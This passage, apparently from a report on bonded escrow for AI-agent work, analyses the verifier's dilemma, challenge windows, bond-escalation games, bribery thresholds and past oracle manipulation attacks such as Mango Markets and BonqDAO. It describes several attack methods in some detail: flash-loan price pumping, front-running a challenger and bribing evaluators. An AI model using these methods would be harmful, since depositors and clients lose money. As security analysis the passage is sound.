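Oddly, how often the provider cheats depends only on the stranger's costs and rewards, and how often the stranger checks depends only on the provider's. So a bigger bond helps the client only if it also raises the stranger's reward. If the bond rose to 2,000 dollars but the reward stayed at 250, the provider would cheat as often as before, the stranger would check half as often, and the share of jobs that are bad and paid for would rise from 12 to 16 percent.

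The stranger also earns nothing on average, since each check costs 50 dollars and one in five brings in 250. With transaction fees, or the inconvenience of tying up 500 dollars during a vote, checking would not be worthwhile until cheating became more common.

### When the client does the checking

The client has much more to lose than a stranger. Conway, So and colleagues (2024), in *opML*, a system that uses challenges to verify AI computations, include this in their version of the calculation. If the checker personally loses *L* when a cheat succeeds, the cheating rate becomes

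*c* / (*r* + *L*).

A client that pays for a worthless report loses 1,000 dollars, so the share of bad jobs falls from 20 percent to 50 / 1,250, or 4 percent. The client still checks 40 percent of the time because the provider's side of the calculation is the same. The other 60 percent of bad jobs go unchecked, so 2.4 percent of all jobs are bad and paid for.

This makes the client the natural checker, and Sharma requires that clients be allowed to challenge. But a client may not know enough to spot a bad report, or may be dishonest. A client that disputes a good report and wins gets its 1,000 dollars back, keeps the report and collects half of the provider's bond. If it loses, it forfeits 500 dollars. Disputing every good report would be profitable if voters got more than about 29 percent of these cases wrong.

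### Why no reward fixes it

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that no system of rewards and penalties can remove the dilemma if verifiers report only pass or fail. In the paper's setting, a provider earns money by training an AI model, and verifiers repeat parts of the training to see whether they get the same result. If checking costs anything, there is no equilibrium in which the provider is always honest and the verifiers always check.

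When the provider is certain to be honest, every careful check ends in a pass. A verifier can therefore report a pass without checking, receive the same payment and save the cost of the check. Raising the reward for catching cheats doesn't help, because there are none to catch.

*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about systems that process transactions away from a main blockchain and post the results there, usually with a seven-day challenge period. Honest processing would be stable if checking were free, but even a small checking cost makes outcomes other than the intended behaviour possible.

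Landis added that this had not yet caused trouble in practice, because the existing rollups still had central operators. Some people also check for their own reasons, such as protecting their own transactions, so real checkers may be more diligent than the incentives calculated for the example job would make them. But a stranger has no such reason to check one company's sales report.

### Paying for checks that find nothing

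One solution is to pay someone to check a fixed share of jobs at random, whether or not cheating is common. With a 500-dollar bond, checking more than 40 percent of jobs makes cheating on the example job less profitable than honest work. At 41 percent, checks would cost an average of 20.50 dollars per job, about 2 percent of the job's price.

That is almost the same amount of checking as the stranger did, but a provider that cares about money would now stop cheating altogether, because the paid checker, unlike the stranger, can make a living when nobody cheats. Sharma describes a way to prevent either side from steering which work gets checked. The client commits to a secret random number before the work arrives, and the system combines that number with a hash of the work to decide whether to check it.

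Random checks save much less when an attacker can steal a large sum with a single false claim. Landis calculates that the checking rate must exceed *z* / (*z* + *s*), where *z* is the gain from a successful attack and *s* is the stake the attacker would lose. If the gain is 24 times the stake, that means checking more than 96 percent of claims.

The client still has to know that the paid checker did the work, and a pass verdict doesn't prove it. A platform could plant some jobs with known defects and pay the checker for finding them. If each find paid 250 dollars, one in five of the checker's jobs would have to be planted to cover the cost of checking them all. Landis points out that somebody must pay for the planted defects, and that checkers might learn who makes them and ignore everyone else's work.

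Zhao and colleagues instead hide the test inside valid training. The provider trains a model in many stages and secretly uses a different, prearranged random seed for some of them. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data. A verifier who repeats a stage can tell which seed the provider used, and earns a reward for identifying each of these changes, called "flags". There are two types of flag, so a guess would often be wrong, and the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the reward for a right one. Honest checking can be stable under this scheme because the verifier must report something it can learn only by repeating the work. The scheme still needs most verifiers to be honest, because they settle disagreements by voting.

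A rough equivalent for the sales report would be to give the checker a copy with one altered figure and pay only if the checker finds it. Finding it would show that the checker had compared the figures with the database, but not that it had thought hard about the conclusions.

Conway and colleagues punish laziness instead, with what they call an attention challenge. The provider first publishes its result in a disguised form, as a hash. Each checker computes the result, combines it with its own address and hashes the combination. If the hash falls below a set threshold, the checker must respond, and if it doesn't, it pays a penalty. Only someone who knows the result can tell whether they have to respond. If the chance of having to respond is *p* and the penalty is *G*, checking is worthwhile when

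*p* × *G* > *c*.

If a check costs 50 dollars and the chance is 10 percent, the penalty must be more than 500 dollars. A lazy checker might still buy the result from someone who has computed it. The method also requires that everyone who runs the computation get exactly the same result, so it could work for a fixed cleaning program but not for the report.

### Cheaper checks

Since the cheating rate is *c* / *r*, making checks cheaper reduces cheating as much as making rewards bigger. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports that UMA's own AI checker is about 90 percent accurate and costs roughly half a cent per question.

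A checker that disputed every job such a model flagged could easily lose money, because each false alarm would cost it a 500-dollar bond. If the model is right 90 percent of the time about both good and bad work, this strategy is profitable only when more than 18 percent of jobs are bad. The checker would do better to spend 50 dollars checking each flagged job before disputing it. It would then break even with just 2.7 percent of jobs bad, compared with 20 percent if it checked every job.

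Judging a report is probably harder than checking who won a match. With the error rates Sun and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5 9B, the filter would reduce the cheating rate only to about 12 percent. Kota also tested three models on 1,189 settled questions from a prediction market and found their errors strongly correlated, so running several models on a report may add less than it seems to. But all three agreed with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and they were right on about 98 percent of those. A checker could skip such cases and spend its money on the others.

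Sharma gives rough limits for relying on outside challengers. If a check costs a small fraction of 1 percent of the job's price, somebody can check every job. If it costs more than about 10 percent, no bond that a provider would sensibly post is large enough to make checking worthwhile for strangers. Checking the example job costs 5 percent of its price, which is uncomfortably close to the upper limit.

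### Who should get the reward?

UMA accepts one dispute per answer, so the first challenger gets the whole reward. A cheating provider can exploit this by watching for a pending dispute and filing its own first, from a different address. It still loses the 1,000-dollar payment, but it collects the challenger's reward. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives this as the reason for paying the challenger only half of the bond. The provider then loses at least 250 dollars, but the honest challenger still gets nothing.

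*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) examines whether a first-challenger rule can reliably cover honest challengers' costs while making a caught cheat lose a substantial part of its bond. It assumes that fewer than half of the challengers are working with the cheat.

The result depends on how challenges are ordered. If the cheat controls the order, its accomplice always comes first, and honest challengers lose what they spent on checking, however large the reward. On many blockchains, the company that assembles each block of transactions can sell first place. Challengers who have already spent 50 dollars on a check will then bid up to nearly the full reward, so even the winner loses money. If the order is random, the reward has to cover everyone's checking costs, and 250 dollars would cover only five challengers who each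 spent 50.

Sharing the reward among all valid challengers gives them no reason to race to be first. Suppose ten people challenge a worthless report at a cost of 50 dollars each, and four of them are the provider's accomplices.

| Bond | Share paid to challengers | Each challenger receives | Provider's net loss from its bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All | 50 | 300 |
| 500 | Half | 25 | 400 |
| 2,000 | Half | 100 | 1,600 |

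In the first row, honest challengers break even. In the second, the contract destroys half of the bond, which hurts the cheat more but leaves honest challengers 25 dollars short. The larger bond hurts the cheat more without leaving honest challengers short. Since the contract can't pay out more than the bond, the bond must be at least the cost of a check multiplied by the number of challengers. Equal shares also give people a reason to file several challenges under different names, so every extra challenge has to cost something.

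A cheating provider can also bribe a challenger not to report the fraud. If the escrow contract hasn't yet paid out, a successful challenge would cost the provider 1,500 dollars in lost payment and bond, but earn the challenger only 250. Any bribe between these amounts leaves both better off. Sharma proposes paying the full reward to everyone who independently finds the fraud, so the provider would have to bribe each of them. This is expensive for the system too, since a 500-dollar bond can fund only two rewards of 250. A client is harder to bribe, because it would want at least the 1,000 dollars it could recover by challenging.

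### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the client and the provider agreed in advance on the exact program for cleaning the database, they don't need voters to settle a dispute about the result. A referee that can run one step of the program can find out who is right without running the rest. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation of computation. Truebit, a system for moving heavy computations off the blockchain, and many rollups also rely on challenges to catch wrong results.

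In the procedure Conway and colleagues describe, the provider and the challenger both run the program and can produce a hash of the computer's memory after any step. They agree on the memory at the start but not at the end. The challenger publishes its hash for the halfway point. If the provider's hash matches, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. They split that half in two and repeat until one step remains. The smart contract then runs that step and rules against whoever got it wrong.

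A program with *n* steps takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up.

| Steps in the program | Rounds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 20 |
| 1 billion | 30 |
| 1 trillion | 40 |

If each side had ten minutes per move and lost by missing a deadline, even the billion-step dispute would take at most ten hours.

One honest challenger can win this way against any number of liars, whereas a jury needs an honest majority. If each of ten checkers has an independent 50 percent chance of being dishonest, the probability that at least one is honest is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. But an honest checker must also have checked the work and be able to get a challenge onto the blockchain in time.

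If both sides are honest, they must get identical results at every step. Rounding in AI models can vary with the hardware, so Conway and colleagues use arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine, and they also fix the random seed. They report running a 7-billion-parameter model on an ordinary PC. To save time, the two sides first use fast processors to find the part of the model where they disagree, then go through only that part instruction by instruction.

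Settling a dispute this way takes little computation, but someone still has to run the whole program to find out that the provider's result is wrong, so the verifier's dilemma remains. A client that can afford a zero-knowledge proof from a system like Solberg's Sable doesn't need to wait out the challenge period or rely on a stranger to check the result.

### A report has no first wrong step

Narrowing a dispute to the first difference doesn't work for the report because there is no agreed program that produces the correct one. Two honest analysts would structure and word the report differently, so a referee couldn't tell who is right from the first difference between their versions. If the parties agreed on an AI model and a seed, the referee could establish only which model wrote the report.

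The client and the provider could narrow some disagreements to a claim the referee can check. If they dispute the report's figure of a 12 percent fall in sales in March, the referee could run an agreed query on the database. But the claim that a price rise caused the fall can be wrong even if every figure is right, because it also depends on assumptions about what else happened that month and on whatever the analyst left out. Debate between AI systems tries to narrow arguments in a similar way, without a fixed program.

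Otherwise the report goes to a vote. UMA's voters are poorly suited to judge it because UMA is meant for facts that voters can independently verify from public evidence, and the sales database is private.

Unreliable voting also discourages people from checking. A challenger gains 250 dollars by winning and forfeits 500 by losing. If voters are right 90 percent of the time, a justified challenge earns an average of 175 dollars instead of 250, and the cheating rate needed for checking to be worthwhile rises from 20 to 29 percent. If voters are right less than about 73 percent of the time, a stranger would lose money by checking even if every report were worthless.

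### How long should the window stay open?

UMA suggests a two-hour challenge period for frequent, low-value claims that are easy to check, especially if users want their money quickly. It recommends a longer one, perhaps a day or more, when a lot of money is at stake and the question takes some thought. By these criteria, two hours is reasonable for the database, because a checker can test it in minutes. The report needs at least a few days, unless capable AI checkers are already watching for it.

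A longer window ties up more of an honest provider's money. Suppose a provider completes 20 jobs a day with a 500-dollar bond on each. A two-hour window locks up about 830 dollars at any time, while a seven-day window locks up 70,000 dollars, plus a week's unpaid fees. This could exclude small providers that do good work.

UMA describes how the Across protocol lets users avoid the wait when they transfer money between blockchains. A third party pays the user at once and collects the money when the window closes. In the same way, someone could pay the provider 980 dollars today and take over its right to the 1,000 dollars. That person would lose the 980 dollars if a challenge succeeded, so they would have a much stronger reason than a stranger to check the report before paying.

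Some defects appear only after any practical challenge period has ended. If the report wrongly attributes the fall in sales to a price rise, the client may reverse the price rise and wait three months before realising that sales aren't recovering. By then it is too late to dispute the claim, as Sharma's draft requires the service that holds the money to reject late challenges, however good the evidence.

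The client and provider could agree to settle the payment quickly but lock the bond for longer. Sharma's default does this on a small scale, paying the provider once a verifier approves and returning the bond only after the challenge period. If they held the 500-dollar bond for three months, the client could recover up to half of what it paid. Someone would still have to decide whether the report was wrong or the market had changed. For losses above the agreed limit, the client would need remedies outside the system, such as legal action, which Sharma's draft leaves open.

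## How do bonded disputes escalate, and how much can a bond protect?

With a challenge period like UMA's, one or two objections are enough to send a question to a vote that takes days. An escalation game is meant to make most votes unnecessary. Anyone who disagrees with the current answer has to put more money behind a different one, and the dispute ends when nobody will raise the bond again. People who expect to lose should drop out while the bonds are still small.

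### Doubling the bond

Reality.eth, an oracle on Ethereum, runs this kind of game. According to its *White paper*, the person asking a question sets a time limit, names an arbitrator and can offer a reward. Anyone can post an answer with a bond. Anyone else can then post a different answer, or the same one, with a bond at least twice as large, and each new answer restarts the clock. If the time limit passes with no new answer, the latest one becomes final. If the first bond is $10, ten doublings raise it to $10,240.

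Suppose the question in the escrow contract is whether the example job meets the order. The provider did the work properly, but a dishonest client denies it. A stranger who has checked the work backs the provider.

| Answer | Posted by | Bond | If "yes" wins, the bond goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Provider | 10 | Provider |
| No | Client | 20 | Provider |
| Yes | Provider | 40 | Provider |
| No | Client | 80 | Stranger |
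| Yes | Stranger | 160 | Stranger, who pays the provider 40 |

If nobody answers again, the client loses 100 dollars. The provider gains 60 of that and the stranger gains 40, after the stranger pays the provider 40 dollars for taking over its answer. Reality.eth includes this payment because the people who find the right answer may not be able to afford to defend it. The stranger's gain doesn't cover a 50-dollar check. It would do better to wait until the client had posted 320 dollars, then post 640 and earn 160.

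The game works best for yes-or-no questions. If the contract asked what share of the price the report deserves, people might not challenge a clearly wrong answer, because they could propose a reasonable one and still lose their bond if the dispute settled on a different answer. A cheat could also hide a false answer by flooding the system with questions that already have correct answers. Reality.eth lets arbitrators charge a fee per question to make flooding expensive.

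### The arbitrator at the end

Anyone can pay the arbitrator to rule on an answer before it becomes final. Reality.eth leaves the problem of getting true information to the arbitrator or, in its own words, "passes the problem on". The arbitrator could be a trusted company, a token vote or a court, and *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer* describes how Kleros fills the role. Everyone who posts a bond is betting on how the arbitrator would rule, so a bad arbitrator makes even the answers it never rules on unreliable.

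Reality.eth is designed on the assumption that people will ask for a ruling once the bond they could win is larger than the arbitrator's fee. A three-person jury that reads the evidence carefully costs at least 156 dollars for the example job, so somebody should ask for a ruling when the bond on a false answer reaches about 160 dollars. Bonds should reach 10,240 dollars only if arbitration costs thousands.

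Letting the bonds climb that far is also dangerous, because the winner collects the loser's bonds. After ten doublings, the two sides have posted a total of 20,470 dollars. If each side is a single person, the difference between winning and losing is that sum plus the 1,000-dollar payment, or 21,470 dollars. Bribing a majority on all four of Accord's panels would cost 6,150 dollars, which is far too much for the job alone but much less than the amount now at stake. The verdict becomes worth more than the bribe at the tenth answer, when the bond reaches 5,120 dollars. Honest participants should therefore call the arbitrator early, or the contract should cap the bonds.

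### Augur's last resort

Augur, a betting platform with its own oracle, has no outside arbitrator. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019), in *Augur*, describe a game that people play with the platform's token, REP. Someone reports the result of an event and stakes tokens on it. To overturn the current answer, its opponents must raise a bond of

2*A* − 3*S*,

where *A* is the total stake on all answers so far and *S* is the stake already behind the answer they want. If the first reporter stakes 10 tokens and the same two answers keep replacing each other, the bonds are 20, 30, 60, 120 and so on, doubling from then on.

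Under the formula, the new answer after every successful dispute has exactly twice as much staked on it as all the others combined. When the dispute ends, Augur destroys a fifth of the losing stake and divides the rest among the winners. The winners have staked 2 tokens for every 1 the losers staked, so they earn 0.8 / 2, or 40 percent, on their stake.

If a bond reaches 2.5 percent of all REP, or 275,000 of the 11 million tokens in existence, Augur forks into a separate version for each possible answer. The growing bonds reach that size within 20 rounds. After the fork, holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens permanently to one version. The version that receives the most tokens settles the disputed bet, and holders who never choose are left with tokens that should be worthless.

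Token holders therefore decide the bet, but the value of their tokens afterwards depends on traders. Peterson and colleagues expect nobody to place bets in a version whose oracle has reported a false result, which would make an attacker's tokens there worthless. An attacker with enough tokens can still win the bets.

Augur forked in 2026 over a bet on NASA's Artemis II mission. The fork was not a surprise attack. According to The Defiant's *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support*, Micah Zoltu, who co-wrote Augur's white paper, had organised a crowdfunding campaign for a fork, partly to weed out inattentive holders. A syndicated article in The Defiant, *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets' Biggest Unanswered Question*, presents the fork as a test under real economic pressure. At the end of August, FXEmpire's *AUGUR* price page listed a token called REPV2_YES_1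 at about 84 cents, which suggests that the "yes" version kept its value. The fork was a useful rehearsal, but it is weak evidence of what holders would do if an attacker surprised them.

Forks also work badly for questions on which honest people disagree. Peterson and colleagues recall a 2006 bet on another site about whether North Korea would fire a missile beyond its airspace. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which hadn't given it, so the site ruled that the launch hadn't happened. Such a case could split Augur into two versions that both keep some value. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that a court needs a way to rule in these cases without splitting its community. A dispute over whether a price rise caused a fall in sales could easily be such a case.

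### What is a false verdict worth?

Each of these systems is safe only for verdicts worth less to an attacker than the cost of corruption, which is the least the attacker could pay to buy the verdict. For a jury drawn from people who stake tokens, Schuh takes this to be the cost of buying a majority of the stake or of bribing the jurors, whichever is lower, and advises applications to bring only disputes worth less than that.

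Attacking a vote can cost much less than the market value of the tokens suggests. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2026) found that 13 wallets controlled more than 65 percent of UMA's votes, enough to pass any answer. An attacker wouldn't have to buy the tokens if the owners of those wallets cooperated. A successful attack can also depress the token's price, which makes the next attack cheaper.

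Peterson and colleagues calculate how much money Augur's tokens can protect. They assume that honest holders move half of all tokens to the true version, so an attacker has to sacrifice the other half. The attacker could capture all the money in unfinished bets, plus side bets assumed to be worth up to half that amount. If *I* is the money in unfinished bets and *C* is the value of all tokens, an attack loses money when 1.5 × *I* < 0.5 × *C*, so the tokens must be worth more than three times the money in unfinished bets.

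In January 2026, REP cost about 78 cents, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. All 11 million tokens were worth about $8.6 million, enough to protect about 2,860 open jobs of $1,000 each. The price had jumped 30 percent that week and then fallen back, and the number of jobs Augur could safely cover changed with it. A proposed successor would create and auction new tokens after a fork, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. Its designers estimate that an attack would cost about 134 percent of the value of all tokens, compared with 92 percent under the old design, but the dollar amount would still depend on the volatile token price.

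### Why checking one job at a time isn't enough

Evaluators' bonds may not deter bribery if they back several jobs at once, even when they exceed the price of each job. Suppose two approvals release the money for a job, and each evaluator has staked 3,000 dollars, which it is certain to lose if it approves bad work. Bribing both would cost a provider about 6,000 dollars, far more than it could collect from a 1,000-dollar job. But if the same stakes back ten such jobs, a provider that holds all ten contracts can submit ten worthless reports, pay 6,000 dollars in bribes and collect 10,000.

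Separate bonds for each job solve this but tie up more money. A contract could also limit the total value of open jobs that one stake can cover.

Side bets are harder to deal with. If people elsewhere have bet 30,000 dollars on whether a well-known agent's work will pass, somebody who is neither client nor provider can profit from a false verdict. Peterson and colleagues call bets that rely on Augur's answers without paying its fees parasitic. They conclude that nobody can ever be sure a public oracle is secure, even one run by a single company, because nobody can count all these bets. This is a serious problem for an election result but a much smaller one for a private sales report that few people have heard of.

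### How large must an evaluator's bond be?

Sun and colleagues give a formula for bribery within a single job. Let *b* be each evaluator's bond, *t* the number of approvals needed to release the money, and *q* the probability that an evaluator who approves bad work loses its bond. Each false approval then costs an evaluator *q* × *b* on average, so it won't take a bribe smaller than that. The attacker needs *t* of them and must spend at least *t* × *q* × *b*. If a false verdict is worth *g* to the attacker, bribery loses money when

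*b* > *g* / (*t* × *q*).

A provider that submits worthless work in the example job gains 1,000 dollars. If two of three evaluators must approve and half of all false approvals lead to a penalty, each evaluator's bond must exceed 1,000 / (2 × 0.5) = 1,000 dollars to outweigh that gain. If only one in ten false approvals leads to a penalty, each bond must exceed 5,000 dollars.

| Chance that a false approval costs the bond | Each bond if 2 of 3 must approve | Each bond if 4 of 7 must approve |
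|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 250 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 2,500 |

A larger committee reduces each member's bond but not the total. In the bottom row, three evaluators together lock up 15,000 dollars for a 1,000-dollar job, and seven lock up 17,500.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- Each bond covers only this job.
- The penalty arrives before the evaluator can withdraw its bond, and applies even if the attack fails.
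- The lost money doesn't return to the attacker. If the system pays it to whoever reports the false vote, the provider's accomplice could report it and collect.
- Evaluators who haven't taken a bribe reject bad work.
- Approving bad work brings an evaluator no other benefit.

The last assumption fails in the example job, because an evaluator that approves without looking saves the 50 dollars a check would cost. If skipping the check saves *s*, the bond must exceed (*g* / *t* + *s*) / *q*, which raises the 1,000-dollar minimum to 1,100 dollars and the 5,000-dollar minimum to 5,500. Sun and colleagues also assume that evaluators care only about money and can trust the briber to pay. Real evaluators may have scruples or doubt that they will be paid, which would make an attack more expensive than the formula predicts.

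### When nobody can prove a vote was false

The chance of a penalty, *q*, is the hardest number to justify. It can be close to 1 when an evaluator approves a database full of duplicates, because anyone with the file can rerun the tests and prove the approval was wrong. But if the evaluator approves a report that blames a price rise for falling sales, there may never be such proof. Sun and colleagues conclude that for subjective work there may be no evidence for any value of *q* above zero. As *q* approaches zero, the bond that the formula requires grows without limit.

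A court could punish evaluators whom a later panel overrules. But then *q* is the chance that the later panel disagrees, which isn't the same as the chance that the first vote was wrong. An attacker can also lower *q* by bribing the second panel. The court would need independent evidence that the second panel is more reliable, such as that panel's record on cases whose answers the court already knows.

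Bonds also don't stop an attacker who can fool evaluators instead of paying them. If the provider can write a misleading report that convinces all three evaluators for 100 dollars, the cost of corruption is at most 100 dollars, however much they have staked. This matters most when the evaluators are AIs that share a model.

### Can the richer side just outbid the honest one?

A dishonest client with plenty of money could keep doubling the bond until an honest provider ran out. Usually, other people can help pay for the provider's side. In Reality.eth, a stranger can take over the provider's answer for a profit. Augur lets many people contribute to one bond, and once bonds pass 0.02 percent of all REP, it allows only one round a week. Peterson and colleagues slowed the process because honest people might otherwise lose by not raising the money in time.

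Backers will put up money only if they can tell who is going to win, and they can when the dispute is about a fixed computation. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, which describes the dispute system of a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, notes that only one result can be correct, so anyone can put up money and successfully defend it. By contrast, a backer of the sales report would have to see a private database and then predict an arbitrator's opinion.

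For the example job, the option to call the arbitrator is probably better protection. If the client has posted 1,280 dollars, the provider can pay 156 dollars for a careful jury instead of posting 2,560. A rich client then has little advantage in the bidding, though it can still spend more on evidence or bribes.

### Challenges meant only to delay

A client can also dispute good work just to delay payment. Making the loser pay usually deters this. Suppose Reality.eth's time limit is one day, the provider opens at 10 dollars and answers every challenge immediately, and the client waits until the last minute each time. Four challenges delay the payment by about four days and cost the client 20 + 80 + 320 + 1,280 = 1,700 dollars, all of which goes to the provider or its backers. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a four-day delay on 1,000 dollars costs the provider about 1.10 dollars.

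The provider's side does have to put up 3,410 dollars in the meantime. Cartesi's *Bonds* says the bonds in its dispute system reimburse honest participants' expenses. For a similar system, Base's *Bond incentives* sets no separate payment for the cost of tying up money and only assumes that the winner's rewards will cover it.

Augur's fork is more troubling because every other unfinished bet has to wait up to 60 days while REP holders choose a version. The 275,000 REP needed to force a fork cost about $215,000 at January's price. If thousands of jobs relied on one such system, a wealthy attacker could freeze payment for all of them by pushing a single dispute to a fork.

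### Providers who can't afford a bond

A provider's past and future work can replace part of its bond. In the checking game from the previous section, with checks on 40 percent of jobs, the provider needed a 500-dollar bond to make cheating no more profitable than honest work. If being caught would also cost it 400 dollars in future profits, a 100-dollar bond has the same effect. A newcomer has no such profits to lose and must post the full amount, as must anyone who can easily start again under a new name.

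Insurance could help newcomers. If honest providers wrongly lose a 500-dollar bond on 2 percent of jobs, the average loss is 10 dollars a job, so an insurer could post the bond for a fee of perhaps 15 dollars. But a provider that risks none of its own money has less reason to be honest, so the insurer would have to charge it part of any loss or check the work before the client sees it.

### Honest mistakes

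A penalty for approving bad work falls on careless and unlucky evaluators as well as corrupt ones. When two approvals are needed, the formula sets the average penalty for a false approval at 500 dollars, whatever the value of *q*. An honest evaluator that wrongly approves bad work in 5 percent of its jobs loses an average of 25 dollars per job, assuming that the court punishes mistakes as often as bribes. It must charge at least 75 dollars to cover this loss and the cost of the check, so three such evaluators cost at least 225 dollars. If *q* is 10 percent, each evaluator loses 5,000 dollars about once in 200 jobs, and many small evaluators couldn't survive a loss that large.

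Evaluators who face penalties only for approving work can protect themselves by rejecting everything, which leaves honest providers unpaid. Sun and colleagues suggest compensating evaluators for the risk, offering appeals at a limited cost, or giving providers another way to get their work accepted. Punishing wrongful rejections too would balance the incentives, but when the report is subjective, they are as hard to prove as wrongful approvals.

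Some mistakes are the fault of whoever wrote the question. On Augur, the person who creates a bet posts a bond and loses it if the bet is too ambiguous to settle. A client could post a similar bond on its acceptance condition. If the evaluators found the condition too vague to apply, the contract could split the 1,000 dollars and return everyone else's bonds.

Others come from evidence that changes during the dispute. Peterson and colleagues describe a bet that relies on a website controlled by the bet's creator. The creator edits the site after each round, and honest people who checked it at different times lose their stakes whichever answer wins. A provider that hosts its own work log could edit it in the same way, so the contract should record a hash of all the evidence before anyone posts a bond.

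## What does the record of oracle manipulation show?

Most of the figures so far for bribes and bonds are calculations. But real payments have depended on oracles for years, and people have attacked oracles for money since at least 2020.

In some of these attacks, the oracle accurately reported a number, such as a token's price, that somebody had manipulated. More honest reporters wouldn't have prevented these attacks, because the reports were already accurate. In other cases, the people who decide the oracle's answer gave a wrong one, or the losing side believed they had.

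### Accurate reports of a manipulated price

The early victims were lending programs, which hold a borrower's tokens as security and use an oracle to work out how much to lend against them. Several took the price from a single automated trading pool. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, describe the usual rule for such a pool. If it holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, every trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged. The price of a token is *y* / *x*, so, ignoring fees, a buyer who adds *m* dollars multiplies the price by

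(1 + *m* / *y*)².

In a pool with 1 million dollars on each side, an attacker can raise a token's price tenfold by spending about 2.16 million dollars. The attacker can then borrow against tokens at ten times their real value and never repay. The attacker doesn't need to own the 2.16 million, because a flash loan provides money without collateral as long as the borrower repays it within the same transaction.

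In February 2020, attackers used flash loans twice against the lending platform bZx and took nearly $1 million in total. In October 2020, an attacker took about $24 million from Harvest Finance by moving the prices of coins that are meant to stay at one dollar. A month later, dai, another coin meant to stay at one dollar, briefly traded at about $1.30 on the Coinbase exchange. The lending platform Compound relied on that price, so its program forced the sale of about $89 million of borrowers' collateral. Nobody has shown that anyone moved the price of dai on purpose.

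The best-known case took place in October 2022 on Mango Markets, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a bet on the price of Mango's own token. He then bought enough of the token on other exchanges to raise its price more than tenfold in under an hour. The oracle correctly reported the new price, which gave one of his accounts a large profit on paper, and he borrowed more than $110 million of other people's deposits against it. He then used tokens he had taken to vote for a settlement that favoured him. That proposal failed, but token holders accepted a later one, under which he returned about $67 million.

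Eisenberg called this a profitable and legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in May 2025. The judge ruled that prosecutors had brought the commodities charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for lack of evidence that he had made a false statement to the platform. Although nobody seriously disputes that he moved the price, the ruling shows that fraud can be hard to prove when someone exploits a program that lends automatically and sets few terms.

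In March 2025, a trader on the Hyperliquid exchange made a large bet that JELLY, a thinly traded token, would fall. The exchange's shared fund had to take over the bet while heavy buying elsewhere drove the price up, leaving the fund with a paper loss of more than $10 million. The validators who run the exchange's blockchain voted to close the market at $0.0095, far below the oracle's price, and the fund ended with a small profit. This saved the depositors' money, but it also meant a small group could overrule the oracle after seeing who would lose.

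A more recent example involves Polymarket's five-minute bets on bitcoin, which settle automatically using a price from the oracle company Chainlink at the end of each period. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) summarises research on about 16,000 of these contracts over two months. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on the Binance exchange in the last seconds before settlement, and sharp reversals afterwards. You'd expect this pattern if traders were moving the price to win their bets, but it doesn't by itself identify who did it or prove what they intended.

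Using an average price makes manipulation much harder. If a price jumps tenfold for one minute, its 30-minute average rises by only 30 percent, so an attacker would have to keep the price high for longer while other traders sold at that price. In simulated attacks by Xiong, Liu and Li, a set of defences that included averaging and automatic trading halts cut the price distortion from about 56 percent to less than 5 percent. However, averages react slowly to genuine price falls, which can leave a lender with too little collateral.

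Losses appear to have fallen since 2022, though the totals aren't strictly comparable. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted 41 oracle manipulation attacks that year, with losses of about 400 million dollars. The Mango attack alone accounted for more than a quarter of that. For 2024, the software security organisation OWASP attributed 8.8 million dollars of losses to price oracle manipulation and another 33.8 million to flash-loan attacks, some of which also work by moving a price. Together, the 2024 figures come to about a tenth of the 2022 total, but one large attack could reverse the decline.

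### BonqDAO didn't wait for objections

BonqDAO, a lending program on the Polygon blockchain, used an oracle called Tellor that worked much like the optimistic mechanisms described earlier. Anyone who staked 10 of Tellor's tokens, then worth about $175, could report a price.

On 1 February 2023, an attacker used it as follows:

1. The attacker staked the tokens and reported an absurdly high price for WALBT, a version of a token issued by the company AllianceBlock.
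2. In the same transaction, the attacker deposited a tenth of one WALBT as security and borrowed 100 million units of BEUR, a coin meant to be worth one euro.
3. Shortly afterwards, the attacker reported a price close to zero. Other people's loans now appeared to have almost no security behind them, so the attacker could pay them off cheaply and take about 114 million WALBT.

BonqDAO's program used the latest bonded report from Tellor as soon as it arrived, although Tellor's developers advised users to wait so that others could dispute it first. A delay of 15 or 20 minutes would have given anyone watching a chance to dispute an obviously false price.

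Early reports put the loss at about 120 million dollars, based on prices from before the attack. The attacker probably made only around 2 million dollars, because few people wanted to buy that much BEUR or WALBT. Most of the loss to other holders came from the collapse in the tokens' value. AllianceBlock later replaced its token.

The same mistake would ruin an escrow contract. Suppose the contract for the example job paid the 1,000 dollars as soon as the provider claimed to have finished and posted a 500-dollar bond. A provider that submitted worthless work and lost the dispute would lose the bond but still be 500 dollars ahead, more than the 400 dollars it would make from honest work. The contract has to check that the posted answer is final before it pays.

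### The Ukraine minerals market

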